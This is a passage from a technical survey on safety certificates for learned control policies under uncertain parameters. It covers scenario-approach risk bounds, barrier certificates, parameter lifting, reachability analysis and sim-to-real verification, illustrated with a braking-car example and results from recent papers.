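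The scenario approach, a theory of optimisation under randomly sampled constraints, accounts for this effect through the number of support samples, which are the samples whose removal would change the solution. The risk bound rises with this number. The braking example has only one support sample.

*Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) applies the theory to policies that maximise the lowest success probability over 200 sampled environments with known transition probabilities. The paper's main algorithm gave risk bounds from 15% to 52%, except on one problem where the bound was 100% and therefore uninformative. A test on 200 fresh environments would allow a bound of 5.6% at the same 99.999% confidence.

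The 5.6% bound does not apply to the training samples. In three versions of a drone problem, Rickard and colleagues measured risks of 6.8%, 7.7% and 9.5% in new environments. These risks are within the scenario approach's bounds, which were between 16% and 44%, but all exceed 5.6%, so an engineer who had treated the training samples as fresh tests would have issued a false certificate each time.

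They also compared their algorithm with an earlier one that computes a separate policy for every environment. The earlier algorithm's risk bound was 5.6%, but that bound applies to the best achievable value V*(ω), so it shows only that a suitable policy is likely to exist. When the earlier algorithm used a policy computed for a different random environment, it fell short of the guaranteed level in 75% to 80% of the drone environments.

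### Environments known only from trajectories

With fresh samples, the engineer doesn't need to count support samples, but still needs the policy's value in each fresh sample. In a physical test, nobody knows the exact transition probabilities. Schnitzer and colleagues (2024) give the example of taking a drone outside on a new day, when the wind is unknown and the only evidence about it is a set of recorded flights.

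Their method splits the sampled environments into a training set and a verification set. Any algorithm can train the policy on the first set. For each environment in the second, the method then does the following:

1. It counts how often each action in each state led to each next state.
2. It turns every count into an interval that contains the true transition probability with high confidence. The result is an interval model, a decision process with a range in place of each transition probability.
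3. It computes the lowest value that the policy could have under any transition probabilities within the intervals, using the robust Bellman equation.

As with the earlier plausible sets learned from data, this lowest value is a lower bound on the policy's true value if all the intervals are correct, and the method divides the permitted error among the unknown transitions. Dividing the error widens each interval less than one might expect. Suppose an action led to a certain state in 200 of 1,000 trials. An ordinary 95% interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.23. If a model has 87,000 unknown transitions, and all the intervals must be correct with probability 0.9999, the interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.29, which is three times as wide. More flights will narrow it. The experiments also pooled the counts of transitions known to have the same probability.

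#### Combining the two layers

The certificate can now be wrong because the verification environments are unrepresentative or because some of the lower bounds are wrong. The main experiments use N = 300 verification environments, each lower bound is wrong with probability at most 0.0001, and the overall confidence must be 99%.

The theorem allows up to m of the 300 lower bounds to be wrong, because the guaranteed probability that all of them are correct is only 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.970, and the remaining 3% exceeds the permitted error of 1%. The guaranteed level is the lowest of the 300 lower bounds. Wherever a lower bound is correct, the true value is at least this level, so if at most m bounds are wrong, at most m of the 300 true values are below it. The risk bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound for a test with m failures, with a permitted error of 1% minus the probability that more than m lower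 bounds are wrong.

| Wrong lower bounds allowed (m) | Probability of more than m | Risk bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | none |
| 1 | 0.04% | 2.2% |
| 2 | below 0.001% | 2.8% |

The formula is valid for any m fixed in advance, so the engineer can use the m that gives the lowest risk bound. Schnitzer and colleagues report a bound of 2.7%, which is close to the value for m = 2 and slightly higher than their theorem requires. If the 300 environments were known exactly, the basic formula would give 1.5%, so not knowing them raises the bound by about one percentage point.

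#### Results

For the drone, the guaranteed success probability was 0.7100. The true lowest value among the sampled environments, which was not available to the method, was 0.7110, so estimating from up to a million trajectories per environment lowered the guarantee by only 0.001. The policy fell below 0.7100 in 0.3% of 1,000 new environments. This is close to the expected rate, since a new environment has a 1/301 chance, or about 0.33%, of being worse than all 300 sampled ones. The risk bound of 2.7% is higher because it also has to hold when the 300 sampled environments happen to be unusually easy.

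The full statement is that, with 99% confidence, the drone has a probability of at least 0.71 of reaching its target without a crash in at least 97.3% of environments. Even in those environments, up to 29% of flights may fail. The certificate is tight, but few operators would accept a drone that could fail this often.

The other problems with 300 verification environments had the same risk bound and similarly tight guarantees:

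| Problem | Value | True worst value | Guarantee | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | success probability | 0.7110 | 0.7100 | 0.3% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | success probability | 0.5949 | 0.5900 | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | success probability | 0.7854 | 0.7767 | 0.4% |
| Betting game | expected coins | 30.78 | 30.65 | 0.5% |
| Chain of states | expected steps (fewer is better) | 127.2 | 128.0 | 0.2% |

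A sixth problem, a network protocol with only 150 verification environments, had a risk bound of 5.5%.

These guarantees are for the better of two training methods on each problem. On the semi-autonomous vehicle problem, the other method produced a policy with a guaranteed success probability of only 0.0002, but its certificate had the same 2.7% risk bound and the same confidence. A low risk bound therefore means little without the guaranteed success probability it applies to.

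A single unusual environment can lower the guaranteed level. A second theorem lets the engineer discard the k lowest results and guarantee the next one, but this raises the risk bound. For the drone, discarding 5 of the 300 results raised the bound to 5.2%, and discarding 10 raised it to 7.5%. The measured risks were 2.3% and 5.7%.

In the braking example, suppose 15 of 300 sampled roads are icy and the rest are wet or dry. The car that brakes at 60 m has a lowest margin of −40 m. Discarding the 15 worst roads raises the guaranteed margin to +10 m, with a risk bound of about 9% at 99% confidence. The engineer has to fix k, the number of discarded roads, in advance or correct for trying several values.

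The interval models need a finite list of states, so they don't work for a neural network that acts on camera images. But the theorem works with any lower bound that has a known confidence. For example, if a policy completes 1,000 episodes in one environment without a failure, the engineer can state with at least 99.99% confidence that its success probability there is at least 0.99. If it does so in all 300 environments, the engineer can state with 99% confidence that it succeeds with probability at least 0.99 in at least 97.8% of environments. This takes 300,000 episodes, but the certificate distinguishes a policy that is fairly reliable everywhere from one that always fails in a few environments.

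### Fitting the value function between samples

A risk bound limits how many configurations fail but does not locate them. One way to find them is to fit a simple function to the values at the sampled configurations. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, use polynomials. A model checker, a program that computes values directly from a model, supplies the value at each sampled configuration. The method then looks for the polynomial whose largest error at these points is as small as possible. This largest error is the margin of the fit, λ. (It is unrelated to the signed margin of a trajectory.)

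The scenario approach extends the result to configurations outside the sample. With confidence 1 − η, the error exceeds λ on at most a fraction ε of configurations, provided that the number of samples is at least

(2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + m + 1),

where m is now the number of coefficients in the polynomial. With n parameters and degree d, m = (n + d)! / (n! d!). For ε = 5% and 99% confidence, two parameters at degree 2 give m = 6 and need 465 samples. Six parameters at degree 4 give m = 210 and need 8,625. An engineer who only wanted to bound the violation risk would need 90 clean tests in either case, because the basic formula does not depend on the number of parameters.

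For the car that brakes at 60 m, the engineer fits the function 60 − 200/a, with a between 2 and 8. The best straight line is 12.5a − 52.5, which is off by at most 12.5 m, at a = 2, 4 and 8. To be cautious, the engineer subtracts this margin from the line and flags every road where the result is negative. This flags the 53% of roads with a below 5.2, although the car fails on only 22% of roads. The best quadratic has a margin of about 4.2 m and flags no road with a above 3.9.

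The guarantee does not hold at every point. Chi and colleagues illustrate the method with a cloud service that admits a request with probability p and repairs a fault with probability q. Their linear approximation of the best achievable success probability is

−0.323 + 0.912p + 0.352q,

with λ = 0.082 and ε = η = 5%. At p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, the formula gives 0.456 and the true value is 0.397, so the error is within the margin. At p = q = 0.2, a corner of the permitted range, it gives −0.07, which is impossible for a probability, and the true value is 0.04. The error of 0.11 exceeds the margin. Such points may make up 5% of the range, and the certificate does not reveal where they are.

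### Vulnerability regions and testing budgets

*Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (Chi, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) uses such fits to look for violations of several requirements at once. Each requirement's vulnerability region is the set of configurations where the fitted value, shifted by the margin in the unsafe direction, breaks the limit. A real violation can lie outside this region only where the fitting error exceeds the margin, so with confidence 1 − η, the violations outside it have a total probability of at most ε.

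The values in this work are extremes over all policies, such as the highest probability of an error that any policy could cause. To study one trained policy, an engineer would first fix θ and then fit J(θ, ω) for that policy. The same argument would apply, because it uses only the values at the sampled points.

The paper then addresses how many random tests it takes to expose every vulnerable requirement. If a region has probability q, then k tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. Adding these probabilities over the requirements gives the expected number of regions that no test has hit. With two regions of probability 0.25 and 0.4, the sum is 0.117 after eight tests and 0.085 after nine, so nine tests are enough for a target of 0.1. This holds even if the regions overlap, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

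A test can hit a flagged region without finding a violation. With the straight-line fit for the braking car, five random tests have a 2% chance of all missing the flagged roads, but a 28% chance of all missing the roads where the car really fails. The paper's theorem for the whole procedure adds the fitting error ε to the chance of missing a region. The theorem is still about hits on flagged regions, so it does not limit the number of real violations that remain undiscovered. The experiments avoid the problem by counting a hit only after the model checker has confirmed it.

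Chi and colleagues also do not use the certified fit. They acknowledge that it can overfit at the sample sizes their formula prescribes, with large coefficients and poor predictions elsewhere, so they replaced it with a version that penalises large coefficients. The new version's margin is only the largest error on the training samples, with no proof that it holds for other configurations. The penalised fit had a smaller average error on each of 20 requirements. The certified fit gave tighter regions, with an average probability of 0.469, compared with 0.540 for the penalised fit and 0.409 for the true violations. Neither fit missed a violation in 200 test configurations.

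The penalised fit has no proven guarantee, so the confidence has to come from fresh samples. Chi and colleagues fixed the regions for 28 requirements in ten families of models, mostly network and distributed protocols, then drew 256 new configurations and checked each one exactly. For 27 requirements, no violation fell outside the region, which limits the probability of such a violation to 3.1%. For the other requirement, one violation fell outside, and the limit is 4.1%. All 28 limits hold simultaneously with at least 97.5% confidence. A single requirement tested alone would have had a limit of 1.4%. The samples used for fitting had been planned for an ε of 20%, so the 256 fresh tests gave a much tighter limit than the theory of the fit would have.

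Raising the polynomial degree reduced the error, but with diminishing returns. In a separate comparison on four of the families, the average error fell from 0.341 at degree 1 to 0.095 at degree 2 and 0.046 at degree 4, while the largest number of samples per family rose from 320 to 560 and then 1,560.

Testing 9 to 13 random configurations was enough to meet a target of missing at most 0.1 violated requirements on average. After ten tests, the average number missed over 64 repetitions was between 0 and 0.094, below the certified limit in every family. So few tests were needed because 34% to 45% of configurations violated each requirement. For a single requirement that 1% of configurations violate, the same target takes 230 tests.

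## Certificates for every configuration in a set

A certificate from random samples leaves out a small, unidentified fraction of configurations. To cover all of Ω, an engineer needs information about the system that test results alone cannot provide, such as a limit on how fast J changes with ω.

### Closing the gaps in a grid

J has a Lipschitz constant L if changing ω by any amount changes J by at most L times that amount. On a grid with spacing h, every configuration is within h/2 of a grid point, so

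W(θ) ≥ (lowest value on the grid) − L · h/2.

A car starts braking with 110 m left to stop, on roads where its deceleration a is between 2 and 8 m/s². It stops in 200/a metres, so its margin is 110 − 200/a. The margin changes with a at a rate of 200/a², which is highest at a = 2, where it equals 50 m per m/s². The lowest margin on any grid that includes a = 2 is +10 m.

| Spacing (m/s²) | Tests | Guaranteed margin (m) |
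|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −15 |
| 0.4 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 31 | +5 |

With a spacing of 1, all seven tests pass with at least 10 m to spare, but the bound certifies nothing because the margin could in principle drop by 25 m between two tests. Policies with smaller margins need finer grids. A car that brakes at 101 m is also safe on all these roads, but proving it this way takes more than 150 tests.

Using a separate L for each part of the range reduces the number of tests needed. Between a = 4 and a = 8 the slope is at most 12.5, so tests at the two ends guarantee a margin of 60 − 25 = +35 m there. With a spacing of 0.2 below a = 4, the whole range needs 12 tests instead of 31.

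Each new parameter multiplies the number of tests. Six parameters with 31 values each require 31⁶ tests, or about 890 million. Random sampling avoids this growth but cannot cover every configuration.

The engineer also has to prove a value for L, because test results can only give a lower bound on it. Tests at a = 2 and a = 3 give a slope of 33, well below the true maximum of 50. For a learned policy, a provable L can be too large to be useful. If each time step can amplify a difference by 10%, 100 steps can amplify it by a factor of almost 14,000.

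### Monotonicity

If J never falls as a parameter rises, the lowest permitted value is the worst. The braking margin always rises with a, so for the car that brakes at 110 m, one test at a = 2 gives the exact worst-case margin of +10 m and certifies the car over the whole range. If J is monotone in each of six parameters, one test at the worst corner replaces the 890 million tests.

A requirement with both a lower and an upper limit can need two tests. Suppose the car that brakes at 60 m must stop before the obstacle but within 40 m of it, on roads with a between 4 and 8. Stopping before the obstacle is hardest at a = 4, where the car has 10 m to spare. Stopping within 40 m is hardest at a = 8, where the car stops 35 m away and has 5 m to spare. Both margins are positive, so the policy is safe on every road in this range.

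*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) applies the same idea to whole systems. A system is monotone if raising any part of the state or any input never lowers any part of the next state. A braking car described by its distance travelled and speed is an example, since weaker braking can only leave it further along and faster. The most slippery road therefore gives the worst trajectory, even compared with roads where the grip changes during braking.

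The monotone method divides the state space into boxes and checks the safety conditions only at the box corners. On a two-dimensional population model, it took 9 simulator queries and 5.2 seconds, while a method based on Lipschitz constants took a million queries and 85.9 seconds. In three dimensions, the Lipschitz method had not finished after 12 hours. The monotone method handled 100 dimensions with 107 queries in about ten seconds.

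Showing that a system is monotone requires knowledge of that system, and a policy can make a monotone system non-monotone. When one car is slightly ahead of another and both brake at 110 m, the leading car slows down first, so the car behind is then faster and the original order no longer holds. Alavi and colleagues avoid this by training monotone controllers. They also note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, though the resulting bounds are often looser.

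Proving monotonicity can be as hard as the original problem. *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* (2019) shows that an efficient test for monotonicity would also give an efficient way to verify the chain. The paper therefore uses simpler sufficient conditions, and its algorithm may return "unknown". Disproving monotonicity is easier because three values that rise and then fall are enough, as in the two-step task at p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

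### Exact parameter synthesis

A parametric Markov chain has a finite number of states, and its transition probabilities are formulas in ω. Fixing the policy turns a parametric MDP into such a chain. The probability of success is then a rational function of ω (one polynomial divided by another), as long as changing ω does not change which transitions are possible.

The division comes from loops. Suppose that when the first step of the two-step task fails, half of the failures are crashes and the other half return the drone to the start. The success probability x satisfies

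x = p(1 − p) + ½(1 − p)x, so x = 2p(1 − p)/(1 + p).

Chi and colleagues explain that the best achievable value V*(ω) is usually piecewise because different policies are best in different regions. For example, if one action succeeds with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, the best value is 1 − p when p ≤ 0.5 and p when p > 0.5.

Once the formula is available, an engineer can ask a solver whether any ω in a region gives a value below the requirement. If the solver proves there is none, the whole region is safe. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) describes this exact check and a second one that gives the solver the equations for all states directly. Both become impractical for large models, partly because the rational function can be enormous.

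Parameter lifting avoids computing the function. It lets an adversary choose the parameters separately in each state, always at one end of their range, which turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. This is the rectangular relaxation again. For the two-step task, its bound of 0.09 was too low to certify a success probability of 0.2, but splitting the range of p helps:

| Range of p | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict for a required 0.2 |
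|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | undecided |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | safe |
| 0.3 to 0.325 | 0.2025 | 0.2275 | safe |
| 0.25 to 0.3 | 0.175 | 0.225 | undecided |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.18 | unsafe |

Repeatedly halving the undecided ranges covers the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 with eight safe ranges after 15 checks, so the policy meets the requirement for every p in that interval. Any range that contains p ≈ 0.276, where the true value crosses the required 0.2, stays undecided however small it is. An engineer who needs a complete certificate has to exclude such ranges from Ω.

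Parameter lifting goes back to *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016), which reports that the method settles at least 95% of the parameter space fairly quickly on models with millions of states and thousands of parametric transitions. The number of parameters limits the method more than the size of the model does. The survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) recommends it for up to about 15 parameters, or for more if the dependence between states matters little. Halving the range of each of 15 parameters just once creates 32,768 regions.

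*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) improves the relaxation by using finer abstractions and refining them where needed. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) extends it to deadlines in systems whose events take random amounts of time, provided that no parameter affects both the timing and the probabilities of events. All these methods need a finite list of states, which a physical machine controlled by a neural network does not have.

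### Barrier certificates

Barrier certificates work with continuous states. Since ω is constant during an episode, it can be part of the state, as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Let f(x, ω) be the state that follows x when the fixed policy π_θ acts in configuration ω. A barrier certificate is a function B that meets three conditions for every ω in Ω:

1. B(x, ω) ≤ 0 for every starting state x.
2. B(x, ω) > 0 for every unsafe state x.
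3. B(f(x, ω), ω) ≤ λB(x, ω) for every state x that is not unsafe, with a constant λ between 0 and 1.

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives these conditions for a single environment, without ω. The conditions imply safety by induction. B starts at or below 0. Whenever B is at or below 0, by condition 2 the state is not unsafe, so condition 3 applies and keeps B at or below 0 at the next step. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

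For the car that brakes at 110 m, let g be the gap and v the speed, and choose

B(g, v, a) = v²/(2a) − g + 1.

B is 1 minus the earlier safety value, gap − v²/(2a). At the start, B = 200/a − 109, which is at most −9 on every road with a between 2 and 8. At the obstacle or beyond it, g ≤ 0 and B is at least 1. During braking, the gap and the remaining stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so B stays constant and condition 3 holds with λ = 1. This proves safety on every road with a between 2 and 8, without any simulation.

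Including ω in B makes the certificate less cautious. If B did not depend on the road, it would have to use the longest stopping distance, giving v²/4 − g + 1. At 20 m/s and 60 m from the obstacle, this equals +41 on every road, while the version that includes a equals −34 on the dry road, which shows that the car can still stop there. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) also uses barrier functions that depend on the model parameter, and cautions that designing for the worst mismatch requires more conservative control.

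Nobody can verify the conditions by hand for a neural network. Lv and colleagues use Lipschitz constants to reduce them to checks at grid points, but the amount of computation then again grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If ten grid points per dimension are enough, a six-dimensional state needs a million points, and adding three physical parameters raises this to a billion.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose certificates and, where needed, policies. Automatic solvers or the proof assistant Lean then check every condition exactly. The system verified 81 of 105 stability and safety problems, including 22 whose certificates the solvers alone could not verify. In one example, a solver timed out on a condition containing a cosine, and Lean accepted the third attempted proof. The policy there is a pair of short formulas, which are much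 easier to reason about than a neural network.

### Reachable sets

Reachability analysis computes a set that is guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach by a given time. If that set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe up to that time. To cover all of Ω, the calculation starts from the box of all initial states and configurations and keeps ω fixed at every step.

The calculation has to account for ω staying the same. Suppose a drone's motors are slightly too strong or too weak throughout a flight, so that it goes w metres too far on the way out and w metres too far on the way back, with w between −1 and 1. A calculation that stores only a range for the position error gets −1 to 1 after the first leg and −2 to 2 after the second, even though the drone ends where it started. Storing the error as a formula in w avoids this, because the two terms cancel.

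In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) describe each set by a linear expression plus an interval for the remaining error. They use CROWN, a method that bounds a neural network's output between two linear functions of its input. For a single unit that outputs max(0, x), with x between −1 and 3, the output is at least x and at most 0.75x + 0.75. The gap between these two lines is the error, which later layers and time steps can magnify. Splitting the input range at 0 removes the error for this unit because the function is a straight line on each side.

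### Proofs about neural-network policies

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, verify neural controllers when part of the machine's behaviour is uncertain. They allow, for example, an unknown component whose output is at most γ times its input. With γ = 0.25, this would include a motor that is up to 25% too strong or too weak, whether the error is constant or varies during the episode.

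Training produces both a controller and a function V that serves as the barrier. The verifier α,β-CROWN then searches for the largest level ρ at which every state with V ≤ ρ leads to another state with V ≤ ρ, whatever the uncertain component and the disturbances do. It computes bounds over boxes and splits a box when the bounds are too loose. The certified region was up to 78 times larger than with an older technique that replaces every nonlinear part with quadratic bounds. This ratio shows how much of the older technique's conservatism was unnecessary, but not whether the region is large enough for a particular machine.

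The largest systems with proofs vary starting states or inputs rather than mass or friction:

| System | State dimensions | What varies | Time covered | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway traffic, Alavi and colleagues | 1,000 | starting densities from 0 to 5, input from 0 to 7.5 | unlimited | 542 s |
| Connected oscillators, Alavi and colleagues | 9,000 | starting angles from 0 to π/16 | unlimited | 396 s |
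| Six coupled quadrotors, Shen and Chou | 72 | starting positions and speeds, by 0.05 | 2 s | 0.20 s |
| Ten-joint arm, Shen and Chou | 40 | starting joint speeds, by 0.1 rad/s | 1 s | 0.05 s |

Alavi and colleagues also certified an oscillator network with 13,659 states in 787 seconds. For the quadrotors, the guaranteed range of positions was on average 1.37 times as wide as the range seen in 100,000 simulations. The bound was looser for the arm, whose hand had a guaranteed horizontal range of 0.84 and a simulated range of 0.48. Splitting the starting box into 512 parts reduced the guaranteed range to 0.74 and took 0.39 seconds.

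A proof can also need repair when the environment changes. Lv and colleagues added five new obstacles to each of four test problems with neural-network policies. Their method changes the certificate, and if necessary the policy, only near the new obstacle. It restored the proof in every case, within tens of seconds on average, but reduced the reward by 16.2%. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases.

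### Full proofs and guarantees from samples

Some recent barrier methods have the same mathematical form but offer only statistical guarantees. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) fit barrier functions to sampled trajectories of a learned policy, then generate states near the uncertain boundary and continue training there. After this further training, the bounds on the probability of a violation were 9% and 18% for a simulated four-legged robot and 10% and 15% for a cart with a pole. The longer version assumes that trajectories in training represent those in deployment, so these bounds do not cover a new configuration.

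Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, combine a worst-case guarantee with a probabilistic one. They first prove that once the system is in a certain set of safe states, no disturbance within known limits can make it leave. They then use sampled disturbances to bound the probability of reaching this set safely. They also prove that, in their setting, no starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever unless such a set exists, so the first part is unavoidable. The disturbances must be independent across time steps, so the sampled part does not apply to an unknown mass or friction that stays fixed.

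| Work | Basis of the guarantee | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | solvers and Lean | proof for the stated equations |
| Alavi and colleagues | checks at box corners | proof if the system is monotone |
| Lv and colleagues | grid with Lipschitz constants | proof if the constants are valid |
| Junnarkar and colleagues | bounds over boxes | proof, apart from a tiny region around the target state |
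| Wu, Ong and Xue | invariant set and sampled disturbances | high probability of permanent safety, with stated confidence |
| Prashant and Easwaran | sampled trajectories | bounds on violation risk, with stated confidence |

A neural network trained to act as a barrier certifies safety only after someone has verified that it meets the barrier conditions everywhere they must hold. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) notes that such a network can satisfy these conditions on its training data and still violate them elsewhere. It proposes monitoring the running system for statistical evidence of violations, which can show that a certificate is invalid, though a lack of such evidence doesn't prove it valid.

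### Do such proofs scale?

Critics object that proofs cover only toy problems. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) observes that learned policies are useful because of their complexity, which also limits how much confidence we can have in them. A common test problem in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) is a quadrotor with six state dimensions and a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit of reachability analysis at hundreds of neurons, while the planners it studies have millions.

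The newer results weaken this objection but do not remove it. Systems with 72 or even 13,659 state dimensions can now be handled, so dimension is not the main obstacle when the structure is favourable. Long horizons remain difficult. When Shen and Chou made the horizon of a quadrotor with a neural controller five times longer, 42% of the computed sets grew without limit. Splitting the starting box reduced this to 24%, but the sets that stayed finite still had a median volume about six times that of the sampled ones.

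The proof need not cover the large network. The 2025 work on motion planners adds a small, verified controller that keeps the robot close to the path the planner proposes. The proof covers the states around that path, so the planner can be of any complexity. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) restricts a learned policy to choosing among control laws that share one certificate. Any sequence of choices keeps the modelled multicopter within the certified set during and after training.

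The same approach works for the braking car. Suppose a neural network drives at up to 20 m/s and makes one decision per second, and a simple rule applies full braking once the gap is 120 m or less. The car can travel at most 20 m past that point before the rule takes over, so it always has at least 100 m left to stop, which is just enough on ice. Raising the threshold to 121 m meets the strict requirement gap > 0. The proof uses only the speed limit and the braking formula, so it holds for any network.

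The simple controller is more cautious than some configurations require. On a dry road, 46 m would be enough for the same rule, but the controller has no information about which road it is on. It also cannot make an infeasible configuration safe, such as ice for the car with the 80 m sensor.

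## What a certificate assumes

The barrier certificate for the car that brakes at 110 m proves that the car stops short of the obstacle if it approaches at 20 m/s, its sensor measures the gap correctly, its brakes engage at once and the road allows a deceleration between 2 and 8 m/s². If one of these conditions fails, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the car. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 150 verifiers, meaning methods that score a robot's behaviour, and likewise concludes that the guarantees of formal verifiers hold only where the safety criterion, the estimate of the robot's state and the assumed dynamics represent the real task. Certificates from sampled configurations also depend on how the engineer drew the samples and chose the policy.

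### Parameters that the certificate leaves out

Suppose the car's sensor overestimates the gap by 15 m. On ice, the car then brakes with only 95 m left and overshoots the obstacle by 5 m. The certificate covers every road in its range but not sensor faults, and more tests on slippery roads would not reveal the problem if the sensor worked during them. The engineer has to add the sensor error e to the configuration, which changes the margin to 110 − e − 200/a.

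*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated drone that had learned to fly around a tree but had little exposure to wind in training.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% |
| One tree, wind of 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree, wind of 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree, wind of 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree, wind of 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees, no wind | 90% |

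They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s, which is more than the data support. The test without wind had 20 flights, and 20 successes in 20 flights only limit the failure probability to about 14% at 95% confidence. One failure in 20 raises that limit to about 22%. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (2025), an earlier set of slides by the same team, reports that adding wind to the training raised the success rate from 55% to 95%.

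*RL-STPA* proposes a systematic hazard analysis as the remedy. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent, then ask how each could result from an action that is missing, mistimed, too weak or wrong for the situation. They also vary conditions that training may have left out, including sensor noise, a partly blocked view, delays of up to five steps, fog and moving obstacles. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot guarantee finding every hazard.

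A certificate that includes a parameter can still fail if the parameter's range is too narrow. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) describes a method that lets a robot policy decline to act and is calibrated to keep violations at or below 5%. Above the calibrated noise range, the median violation rate was 5.4% at a noise level of 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. The paper recommends calibrating over a slightly wider range than the one expected in use. This helps when conditions fall slightly outside the expected range, but the engineer still has to guess how far outside they will fall.

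### Simulation and reality

Most of the tests in earlier sections took place in simulators, so their certificates apply to a real machine only if the simulator is accurate enough. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, examined this step with a cart that balances a pole and with a quadrotor. Their method works as follows:

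1. A simple linear model of the machine gives a controller and a region of starting states from which that controller is provably safe in the model.
2. An evolutionary search trains a neural-network policy on starting states and disturbances from this region.
3. A statistical test draws new scenarios. The policy passes if none of them produces a violation, which shows with 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios would.
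4. If the policy fails, the failures join the training scenarios and training resumes. If it passes, the method enlarges the region in one direction and repeats the process.

The final region was 6.14 times as large as the provable one for the cart and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. If these are ratios of volumes, as the paper's objective suggests, both regions grew by about 57% per dimension on average, since the cart has four state dimensions and the quadrotor has twelve. Four standard reinforcement-learning methods failed the same test, with violation rates from 2.6% to 54%.

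Passing in simulation did not guarantee success elsewhere. A cart policy that had passed in the first, smallest region later failed to stabilise the pole. Neither of the two first-stage quadrotor policies completed its course in a more detailed simulator. The linear controller, which had a mathematical proof, failed on the real quadrotor when a powerful fan blew on it. The final neural policies worked on hardware, but two cart policies with similar certificates behaved very differently. Their lowest returns in simulation were 448 and 445. On the real cart without the fan, the first took 699 to 941 steps to settle, while the second, trained with sensor and motor noise, took 58 to 85.

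Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer to hardware. But the final policies had also trained for longer, so the size of the region may not be the cause. The hardware results include returns, settling times and tracking errors but no violation rate, so we cannot compare the real risk with the certified 1%.

#### Bounding the gap

An engineer can allow for a known simulation error. If the simulated stopping distance is never more than 10 m too short, a car that stops with more than 10 m to spare in simulation can be certified to stop in time on the road. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) measures the difference between simulator and hardware, adds it to the model as uncertainty and verifies the controller against that model.

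A certificate's bound has to cover the kinds of error that actually occur. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) re-examines a wheeled robot whose controller was designed to allow for the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator, on the assumption that the simulator had no randomness. With realistic noise, the robot collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. The paper's method estimates the gap separately for each state and action and allows for noise. It still bounds only the gap between the model and the simulator, and assumes that the simulator is close to reality.

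#### Using real trials as the evidence

Real trials can correct a simulator without any assumption about its accuracy. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some tests both on the robot and in simulation, and many more in simulation alone. The estimate of real performance is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired tests.

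If the simulated average is 0.90 and real scores average 0.15 lower in the paired tests, the corrected estimate is 0.75. On pick-and-place tasks with 60 paired tests, this correction reduced the number of hardware trials needed for an equally narrow confidence interval by 20–25%. There was no reduction when real and simulated scores were uncorrelated. Wan and colleagues add that the correction applies to only one policy, so retraining would require new paired tests.

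The method in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) needs no pairs and tests each possible value μ of the average score by betting against it. The bettor starts with wealth 1, and each real trial with score y multiplies this wealth by 1 + λ(y − μ), where the stake λ must be fixed before the trial. If μ is the true average, the wealth does not grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 therefore rules out μ with 95% confidence.

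Suppose y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and the engineer wants to rule out a failure rate of 10%. With λ = −1, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and each failure multiplies it by 0.1, so 32 successes in a row are enough. With the most aggressive stake, 29 are enough, the same number the basic formula gives for tests with no failures, but a single failure permanently reduces the wealth to zero.

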